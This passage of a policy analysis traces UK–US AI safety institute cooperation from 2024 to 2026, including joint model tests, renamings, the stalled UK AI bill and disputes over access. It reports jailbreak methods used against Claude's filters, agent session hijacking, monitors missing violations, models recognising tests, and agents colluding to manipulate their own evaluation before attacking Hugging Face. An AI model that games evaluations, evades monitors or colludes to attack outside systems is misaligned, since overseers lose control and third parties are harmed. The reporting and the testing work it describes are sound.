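The lower scores are less informative because o1 kept making errors when it used software tools or formatted its answers. The testers adjusted their agents to help it recover, but thought a better-tuned version might have scored higher. The British institute added that it hadn't had time to find the full extent of o1's abilities.

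The science was still unsettled. The upgraded Claude scored 36 per cent on the British apprentice tasks in November, but 46 per cent in December, when it served as a comparison model and the set had one task fewer. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also contains an error. Its summary gives o1 the same 46 per cent as Claude, while the detailed results and the American announcement give o1 36 per cent, which is probably right. Anyone who wanted to make these scores a legal condition for releasing a model would first have had to deal with such problems.

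The scores are now out of date, and the institutes' work has broadened since 2024, when they mainly tested what a model could do. By 2025 they were also working on the defences around a model before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes, under separate agreements with the company, attacked successive versions of its system for blocking jailbreaks.

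More recently, the British institute has studied whether models tend to misbehave without being asked to. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulations where each worked as a research assistant inside an AI lab, and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They also checked whether the models could tell a test from real use, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while it is being tested. Shevlane and colleagues had proposed testing for such tendencies, as well as for dangerous abilities, in May 2023, but the 2024 reports contained almost nothing on tendencies.

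### The network of institutes

At the April signing, Raimondo had spoken of a global network of government-backed scientific bodies, and Hogarth wrote in May that Britain wanted to build one. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration in Seoul on 21 May, with an annex on cooperation in safety science, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists the other members as Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

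Before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta had released for anyone to download. This fulfilled the memorandum's promise to jointly test a publicly accessible model. The exercise was in one respect more collaborative than the tests of Claude and o1, because the three teams ran the same tests, met every week and shared their code.

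The tests were harmless and mostly too easy. The model answered primary-school arithmetic problems, questions about passages of text, and general questions in 14 languages. The teams wanted to know whether three governments would get the same results if they gave one model the same test. At first they didn't, and their arithmetic scores differed by more than five points. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* traces this to how each team's software read the answers and how long it let the model reason. After the teams corrected the code, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

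The reading test gave a wider spread, which the teams couldn't remove by fixing a bug. The Americans let the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving their prompts, and it scored 82.7. Singapore gave it basic instructions with a few worked examples and got 77.5. Britain used basic instructions alone and got 73.3. All three results are defensible. The American result shows what a determined user might get out of the model, and the British result shows what a casual user would get. But if the test had measured help with a weapon and the law had set a limit of 80, the model would have been legal according to the British result and illegal according to the American one.

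Later exercises went ahead without visible American participation. Singapore, Japan and Britain led one on safety in different languages, published in February 2025. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list the United States among the participants. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, which covers a third exercise, on agents, does not list it either.

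In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The United States was still a member, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omitted the word "safety", which both countries' institutes had already dropped from theirs.

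### Which promises they kept, and who led

| Promise of April 2024 | What followed | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared approach to evaluations | Common software, comparison models and error estimates, but mostly different tests | In part |
| Joint test on a public model | Llama 3.1, October to November 2024 | Yes |
| Joint research | Published work on testing methods; anything beyond that is hard to see | In part |
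| Staff exchanges | The governments promised only to explore them | Impossible to judge |
| Information sharing | British results on Claude in June 2024, then exchanges during the joint tests | Yes, to an unknown extent |
| Partnerships with other countries | A British agreement with Canada in May 2024, then the network | Yes |

The institutes also tested unreleased models together twice in two months, which they had not promised to do. The companies' cooperation made this possible more than the memorandum did. In his May 2024 report, Hogarth mentions staff secondments with Canada but none with the United States.

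Britain was clearly ahead in funding and methods in 2024. Its institute had a far larger budget than the American one and had built the software that both used. It also wrote many of its own tests, whereas the American institute's published results relied almost entirely on public ones. The British institute was testing new models before its American counterpart had an agreement with any lab.

The British institute's lead in staff was probably real too. Donelan's department had one AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June 2023, and by the following May his institute had more than 30 technical researchers. But the American institute could call on specialists at the National Security Agency and other large bodies, so its headcount would understate what it could do.

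This makes it hard to argue that Britain learned how to test models from Washington. The British government supplied the money and the institution, but much of the expertise came from a community that spanned both countries. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, had come from OpenAI, two of its three research directors were Oxford academics, and its advisory board included the Canadian Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ. In the same report, Hogarth announced an office in San Francisco so that Britain could work "hand in glove with the US" and recruit where the labs were.

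Britain's lead also gave it no power over the labs. Hersey (2024) reviewed the first joint tests in November 2024 in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*. He saw Britain leaning away from a law that would make developers hand over their models, and doubts about the American institute's future. The tests of Claude and o1 went ahead because Anthropic and OpenAI allowed them. In September 2026, Anthropic kept a new model out of British pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

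## From safety to security under Trump and Starmer, 2025

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending companies' duty to report their largest training runs. Three days later he signed an order directing officials to undo any actions taken under Biden's order that hindered American leadership in AI, and to write a new action plan. If Britain had taken its view of AI risk from Washington, that view should now have changed too.

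Britain's new government, however, was already talking about AI differently, so ministers who talked about growth that February weren't necessarily repeating Trump. On 13 January, a week before Trump's inauguration, Keir Starmer's ministers published the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Matt Clifford, who had helped Rishi Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit, wrote it. The plan was about data centres, computing power and getting more of the economy to use AI.

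### Two refusals in Paris

France held the third AI summit on 10 and 11 February. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports more than a thousand participants from over a hundred countries, and describes a deliberate move away from safety towards investment and the spread of AI. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, the American vice president said he had come to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Vance, 2025). He said American AI must stay free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship. He also warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. His examples were European Union laws, but Britain's online safety law and digital services tax also affected those companies.

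About sixty governments, including China's, signed a closing statement in favour of open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI, but Britain and the United States did not. A British spokesperson, quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, said the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security".

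The American government gave no official reason for refusing to sign. CSIS reports that the administration disliked the text's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Law Gazette concluded that the two countries had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". Britain had found the text too weak, while Vance's speech suggested that Washington wanted less international regulation of any kind.

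Downing Street denied following the Americans. "This isn't about the US," a spokesperson told the BBC. According to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, Starmer's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position". That claim is hard to take at face value, because Vance had spent a quarter of an hour that day setting out his government's general position.

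Britain's stated reason was nevertheless more plausible than it looked, since a government worried about weapons and loss of control could have been disappointed with the statement without American influence. Some of the people most worried about catastrophic risk also disliked it. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, urged countries not to sign because the text was so vague, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

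But Britain had drafted a fairly vague declaration for Bletchley, and it could have signed this one and complained about the gaps. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute struggled to find anything in the text that the government disagreed with. Ministers also had a diplomatic reason not to sign, because Trump was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium that week and Britain was trying to stay on good terms with him. The University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* attributes the refusal to strategic alignment with the United States and an older British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. That seems the most reasonable account, though it doesn't establish how much each motive mattered.

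### What Britain dropped from its institute's remit

Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and says it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work with the defence ministry's scientists.

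Ruling out freedom of speech as a topic was odd, since it had not been among the institute's four original priorities in 2023. Vance, however, had complained about both bias and censorship in Paris. British officials may not have copied his speech, since American conservatives had been making the same complaint for years. But ruling out both topics makes more sense as reassurance for Washington than as a description of the institute's work.

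Kyle (2025) went further in that direction in *AI Security Institute*, his written statement to Parliament of 24 February. He credited American companies with having "led the way in taking security risks seriously" and said the institute would test models from any country, whether or not their developers published the weights. A month earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed Washington with a powerful model that anyone could download.

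Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities its staff had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, still the chair, also said the institute had focused on security from the start. This is mostly right, since none of the published results of the 2024 joint tests concerned discrimination. But "always" is an overstatement, because effects on society had been one of the four founding priorities. Kyle left bias to other programmes in his department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing discrimination by AI.

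Kyle still warned about loss of control. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited the international report that Yoshua Bengio had led after Bletchley. He wrote that risks might come not only from malicious people "but from the models themselves", and that Britain must not ignore them. He gave the same warning in his statement to Parliament. These warnings suggest that he was not just trying to please the Trump administration.

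Critics still thought the change was real. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Birtwistle described a pivot from "safety" to "national security" and linked it to the refusal in Paris. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute objected to the partnership with defence scientists, which it took as a sign that Britain was turning to military uses of frontier models. It argued that weaknesses in these models could themselves endanger national security.

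Britain gave up the broad meaning of "safety" that Kamala Harris had argued for in London in 2023. The remaining subjects were close to Sunak's original agenda of misuse and loss of control, so the renaming moved Britain further from Biden's position but not far from its own position at the Bletchley summit.

### America's version

According to CSIS, rumours had spread in Paris that the American institute would soon drop "safety" from its name too. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST and continued to evaluate models. NIST (2025) describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the American government for testing and research on commercial AI.

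Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past. CIO Dive quotes him as saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He wanted the centre to look for vulnerabilities and threats in American and foreign systems. His announcement also tasked it with guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The centre was Britain's closest partner in model testing, and it now had a duty to oppose the kind of law that British ministers had promised to pass.

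Americans disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie called the change a continuation of the core mission under a new name. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. The two were looking at different parts of the job, since the testing continued but the government now justified it as serving the success of American industry. In *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), Nextgov also expected more attention to the potential of commercial systems, alongside evaluation of their safety.

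The table compares the missions as the governments described them. The later British mission comes from the AI Security Institute's current page, which also lists the institute as part of the Cabinet Office.

| | Before 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| British mission | To prevent surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI | To give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and to develop and test ways of reducing them |
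| British subjects | Misuse, effects on society, weak safeguards, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime, and risks from the models themselves |
| American mission | Standards, guidance and tests, linked to Biden's order | Industry's main contact for testing and research on commercial AI |
| American subjects | Dangerous abilities, but also watermarks, privacy and discrimination | Abilities, vulnerabilities and threats in American and foreign systems |

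Britain renamed its institute nearly four months before the United States renamed its own, so Kyle could not have copied CAISI, although he may have anticipated it. The institutes' missions also diverged. The British institute's mission is still mainly about risk, a word that does not appear in NIST's short description of CAISI's role.

### The missing AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. According to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, the planned law would have required them to give their models to the institute for testing. This would have replaced voluntary access with a legal duty.

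Ministers had been expected to introduce the bill by the end of 2024. In late February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that it would not appear before the summer. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* attributes the news to three Labour sources and says ministers had become reluctant to do anything that might discourage investment by American technology companies. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* describes the delay as an attempt to please the Trump administration. Computing adds that fear of an American backlash had already delayed the bill more than once.

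These reports agree partly because they seem to share the *Guardian*'s anonymous sources, so together they are little more than one piece of evidence. The law firm Lewis Silkin wrote more cautiously of a "possible shift in policy" in *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025). Still, sources in the governing party had no obvious reason to invent a motive that made their own ministers look weak.

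A second delay followed in June. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reports that Kyle now wanted a wider bill, covering copyright as well as safety, which would have to wait for the next session of Parliament. The copyright dispute was domestic. Ministers had proposed to let AI companies train on published work unless its owners opted out, and the Law Gazette reports that one peer compared this to having to stick "do not steal" labels on all your belongings. Musicians, writers and publishers could make a copyright bill difficult for any British government, regardless of who was US president.

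Copyright doesn't explain the first delay, though, or why ministers didn't pass a short law on testing while they argued about the rest. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said a month earlier that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

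By then ministers were more open about their dependence on foreign companies. In December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, 2026). His premise was that most frontier development happens in the United States and China (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). Days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats had privately assured Trump's officials that Burnham would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

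This fits what Dolowitz and Marsh call indirect coercion. Ministers worked out for themselves what the consequences of pursuing the bill might be, and no American official is known to have ordered Britain to abandon it.

### The tests that went on

Kyle announced no cut to the institute's budget in February 2025, and the institute's technical staff roughly tripled between May 2024 and 2026. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside research on keeping advanced AI under human control. The fund's partners included Canada's safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic. Its launch suggests that loss of control had not become an embarrassing subject.

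Testing with the Americans also continued. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each publicly described their work with both institutes over the preceding months, mostly on the defences around their models.

At Anthropic, the institutes got past the filters meant to stop the Claude models from helping with weapons, for example by disguising forbidden requests in code or falsely claiming that a human had already approved them. Anthropic fixed specific holes and redesigned part of the filtering system. At OpenAI, American testers found that an attacker could take control of sessions in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, while British testers looked for ways around the biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI changed those safeguards in response.

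Both accounts come from the companies, which had an incentive to present the weaknesses as solved. Finding one weakness also doesn't show how many others remain. But the work required early access, internal information and repeated attempts over months, and the companies allowed all of this to an American office under Trump and a British one under Labour. Staff in both offices were doing much the same job as before, and it was arguably more useful, since a company can fix a specific weakness but can't do much with a score of 36 per cent.

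### A deal on technology, and its suspension

During Trump's state visit, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, on 18 September 2025. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* sets out plans for joint research programmes, for exports of American and British chips, data centres and models, and for "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", a phrase that echoes Britain's 2023 white paper.

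One clause gives the institutes "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" and lists three tasks: better measurement and standards for AI models, a better understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and staff exchanges. The 2024 memorandum also included staff exchanges, but the new clause has no equivalent to its promises of a joint test and information sharing. The word "safety" appears only in the passage on nuclear power.

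The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership. The deal clearly changed the partnership's language, but it probably did not strengthen the partnership, because the text creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to spend money. It also leaves existing agreements unchanged, so the institutes could continue under the 2024 memorandum whatever happened to the new deal.

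The technology deal was to take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate agreement about tariffs and trade, which the two governments had reached in May. In December the United States decided that there had not been enough progress and suspended the deal. Michael West Media's *US suspends technology deal with Britain* (2025) reports that British officials confirmed the suspension on 15 December, about a week after it happened. A statement quoted in Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) refers to the section that contains the condition about trade progress.

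The dispute had little to do with frontier AI. Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) names digital regulation and food standards as the American concerns. Britain had also just confirmed it would keep its 2 per cent tax on digital services, which raises about £800 million a year, mostly from American companies. A British official quoted in City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move* called the suspension "hardball negotiating" and said, "We'll stand our ground."

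The two sides resumed talks in February 2026, but by late October they had revived only part of the deal, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). They still disagreed about the digital tax and online safety, and companies had abandoned some of the investments announced alongside the deal. Burnham's government had said it was willing to discuss the tax. Meanwhile, the institutes kept working together.

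### Words or substance

The bill is the main evidence that Britain followed Washington in substance. Compulsory testing would have changed what the labs had to do in Britain, and if the *Guardian*'s sources are right, ministers put it off because they worried about the American reaction. The refusal in Paris is weaker evidence because Britain had a believable reason of its own. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* notes that many people saw the refusal as a reversal of Labour's plans to regulate, but the Paris statement imposed no duties on companies, so Britain could reject it without giving up any policy.

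The other reading is that Kyle changed the institute's name to protect its work. The institute kept its access to models, gained staff and put new money into research on control, while its new name dropped "safety", the word most likely to irritate Washington. "Security" was also easier to defend at home, to a Treasury looking for savings or a voter worried about fraud. No published document shows that Kyle reasoned this way, and he may have believed that the new name was more accurate. But the results fit this reading better than a retreat from catastrophic risk.

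Each reading is right about a different part of the policy. Britain gave way early on law, where it feared losing investment and access to models, although there was no known American demand. It held out on the digital tax, where giving way would have cost a definite sum of money. It also kept funding research into the dangers of AI, which Vance had said he would not discuss. Ministers would have been expected to drop a framing borrowed from the White House first, but they kept it and gave up the legal power to act on it.

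## Access to American models and Britain's push for global rules, 2026

Britain still had no law on frontier AI in 2026, so the AI Security Institute could test a new American model before release only if the developer agreed. That year the American government began deciding who could use the developers' newest models, and by September it was asking developers not to share those models with the British institute.

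### Washington takes charge of access

American restrictions on foreign access to AI models began in the first half of 2026. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the American government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Limits on OpenAI's models followed. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that on 7 July the House of Commons science committee cited both as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for technologies tied to growth and national security. The MPs also accused ministers of an "opportunistic approach" to scientific agreements with other countries, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*.

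Ten days later CNBC reported that the White House was choosing which organisations could have the newest models. Until then Anthropic had picked the users of Mythos, its cybersecurity model, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar scheme called Daybreak. Constantin (2026) explains in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that both lists now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation "voluntary", but CNBC's two sources disagreed. The two descriptions may be largely compatible, because a company can feel unable to refuse a request that no law backs.

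On 1 September Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1, for general use, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. The safeguards block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the British institute. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) and Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). British testers could presumably have studied Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but its filters would have hidden some of the abilities they most wanted to measure.

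Anthropic did allow some outside testing. It gave METR, a Californian non-profit, ten working days with Mythos 5.1, along with the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. But METR (2026) made only a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. It did not assess hacking, one of the British institute's main subjects, although Anthropic rated the model's hacking abilities as the strongest of any it had released.

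In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to extend access to partners in the U.S. and abroad. Anthropic did not describe any restriction requested by the government, though readers could guess that there had been one.

### The request and its reversal

Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which handles cybersecurity policy for the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

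A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before the models went to partners. There is some logic in this, because whoever first has a model that finds unknown flaws in common software can repair their own systems before anyone else learns of the flaws. Each extra user, even a friendly one, also makes a leak more likely. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so the delay that protects American systems leaves British ones exposed for longer. The British institute also tests for dangers other than hacking, and the official's reason doesn't apply to those tests.

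The official added that Washington wanted to go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Even if it had, British testers had previously received Anthropic's models before release, perhaps because American testers had finished sooner. The Bletchley testing plan gave some support to the American position, since it gave each government a role in testing its own country's models, but it also provided for sharing the results.

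On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again give Britain early access to their models without defying the administration. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) called the reversal a big win for Britain but expected a fight to follow because ministers were preparing to call for international regulation.

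Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. But the institute had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, so the gap for that model was at least 40 days.

### Why Britain could not insist

No British official could order Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1, fine it for refusing, or delay the model's release. Even after the reversal, the institute depended on the company's permission and, in practice, on the White House's. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of legal powers over access among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. It also pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that a company will report an incident, or act when the institute considers a model more dangerous than the company does.

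A British law requiring testing might not have helped in September. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and a company that merely found testing a nuisance would probably comply. But Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so Britain would have had no sale to forbid. If the White House had still objected, Anthropic would have had to choose between defying a British order and defying the American government, which could regulate all its work, whereas Britain could only close its own market.

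Ministers had put off their AI bill in 2025, and Labour sources told the *Guardian* that this was partly to avoid provoking Washington. Britain went without the law and still lost its early access, at least for a while. But the dispute also supports Jonathan Reynolds's argument that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, because the White House had shown that it was willing to hold models back even from an ally with no such law.

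Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They want it to help British firms that test AI become trusted suppliers, and to do more research on problems such as how to identify and trace the actions of AI agents. They think other countries may accept it as an honest broker because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. This would be a sensible precaution, but it can't fully replace early testing. An institute that first sees a model on the day of its release can warn people about a weakness but can't get the developer to fix it beforehand.

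### An alliance that still worked

The two governments were cooperating closely on other matters. Andy Burnham met Donald Trump at the United Nations in New York on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. That evening, in his first speech to the General Assembly as prime minister, Burnham announced that Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he gave no further detail. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, so British testers lacked the American model best able to carry out the AI-enabled attacks that the partnership was meant to defend against.

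In December, American officials briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on newly discovered weaknesses in encryption. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the British agency confirmed the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use, though it saw no immediate threat. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses of this kind while testing unreleased models and had told the American government first.

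The news therefore went from the companies to Washington and then to London. Intelligence allies often work this way: the country that owns a secret decides what to share and when. This works for warnings, because Britain can act on one without seeing all the evidence behind it, but not for model evaluation, because a tester who receives only a summary has to trust whoever wrote it.

### Two plans for the G20

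The United States chaired the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2026, and Britain was due to take over in December. On 1 September, the day Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, opened a two-day G20 meeting in North Carolina. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said Washington would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and Elon Musk joined by video. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

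Three weeks later, in his United Nations speech, Burnham promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency and to seek a single set of global principles and standards. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI.

The two governments disagreed, but their proposals were partly compatible. Washington objected to new institutions, and countries can agree on principles and technical standards without creating one. However, without a shared body to check compliance, each government would judge its own companies.

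Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, did after the 2008 financial crisis, according to Politico's analysis in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). Brown brought rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation. His 2009 London summit also set up the Financial Stability Board, the kind of international body Washington doesn't want for AI. The board's chair recently told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. Brown's task was easier than Burnham's because the banks had already failed and the American government wanted joint action.

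Britain also strengthened its ties with Canada. On 13 October, two days after the *Telegraph* reported the American reversal, the two countries renewed their 2024 partnership on AI safety. Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists three areas of work:

- compatible security standards, so that each country can recognise the other's
- better information sharing, with sensitive reports going through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand
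- regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them, with possible staff exchanges and coordinated tests

The Cabinet Office also mentioned that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations in September. This made Canada a natural partner for Burnham's plan. But Canada could not make up for lost access to American models, and the partnership's most sensitive reports still go through an alliance that includes the United States.

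### The institute's letter

On 30 November Burnham warned the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could build itself without human control. He had asked the AI Security Institute to publish a letter, dated the day before, in which its directors briefed him on the danger.

De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Henry de Zoete is the former Downing Street adviser who, according to Dunn, arranged for the British government to hear the labs' warnings in 2022.

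The danger they described is the loop I. J. Good set out in 1965. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains that AI agents now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge the results. If the loop stops needing people, it becomes recursive self-improvement. The primer acknowledges that progress could slow as well as speed up, a question Good had left open.

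ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the letter, gives the main figures. OpenAI reported that for each day one of its researchers works, that researcher directs agents through almost six eight-hour days of work, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that take several hours without human help. At Anthropic, AI led 26 per cent of research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. METR estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as a result.

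These figures suggest that people, computing power or something else still limits progress. The work done by OpenAI's agents had risen almost twelvefold in under a year, while METR estimated only a doubling in the pace of improvement. In September, Anthropic had also judged the risk from automated AI research to be low, because Mythos 5.1 was still much less capable than the company's human researchers. The labs, which supplied some of the most striking figures, know their own operations best, but companies that sell AI agents also benefit from reports of how much those agents can do.

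The institute had its own measurements of hacking. According to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, it had found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. With a doubling time of eight months, a model that can manage a one-hour task will manage one of nearly three hours after a year:

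2<sup>12/8</sup> ≈ 2.8

With a doubling time of five months, it will manage one of more than five hours:

2<sup>12/5</sup> ≈ 5.3

De Zoete and Burnikell also worried that people could no longer supervise the agents properly. Around 30,000 agents worked at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automatic monitor flagged about 100,000 records of their work as suspicious, and people read only about 50 of them.

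Using AI to supervise other AI had problems too. In the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 per cent of known violations when it checked another model's behaviour. It missed 51 per cent when it could also read that model's written reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning made the violations sound justified. In 85 per cent of the institute's trials, GPT-6.2 Astra also recognised that it was being tested, although the testers had tried to disguise the trials.

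One such case had already occurred outside a test. In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to keep separate, worked together for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

The directors' conclusion was more cautious than Burnham's talk of a tipping point. In the passage he read to MPs, reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people could learn to oversee it. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work for much more capable systems.

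### The Manchester Compact

Burnham responded by proposing an international agreement he called the Manchester Compact, which he wants G20 countries to make during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. Most of them call for safeguards that Britain itself lacked, as shown by the gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had identified twelve days earlier.

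| Burnham's guardrail | Related gaps in Britain, according to the committee |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in | No powers to restrict or halt deployment; too few controls on models that companies use internally |
| Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents | No compulsory incident reporting; too little protection for whistleblowers |
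| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | No legal power to obtain models; no independent verification of safety claims |
| AI is a force for good, serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as published weights |

Burnham asked companies to be transparent, offered to have the institute evaluate their models, and offered its expertise to other countries, but he did not propose a British law to close these gaps. He promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services, data centres and IT providers and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That bill would mostly put duties on the organisations that suffer attacks, whereas the second guardrail concerns the companies that build the models.

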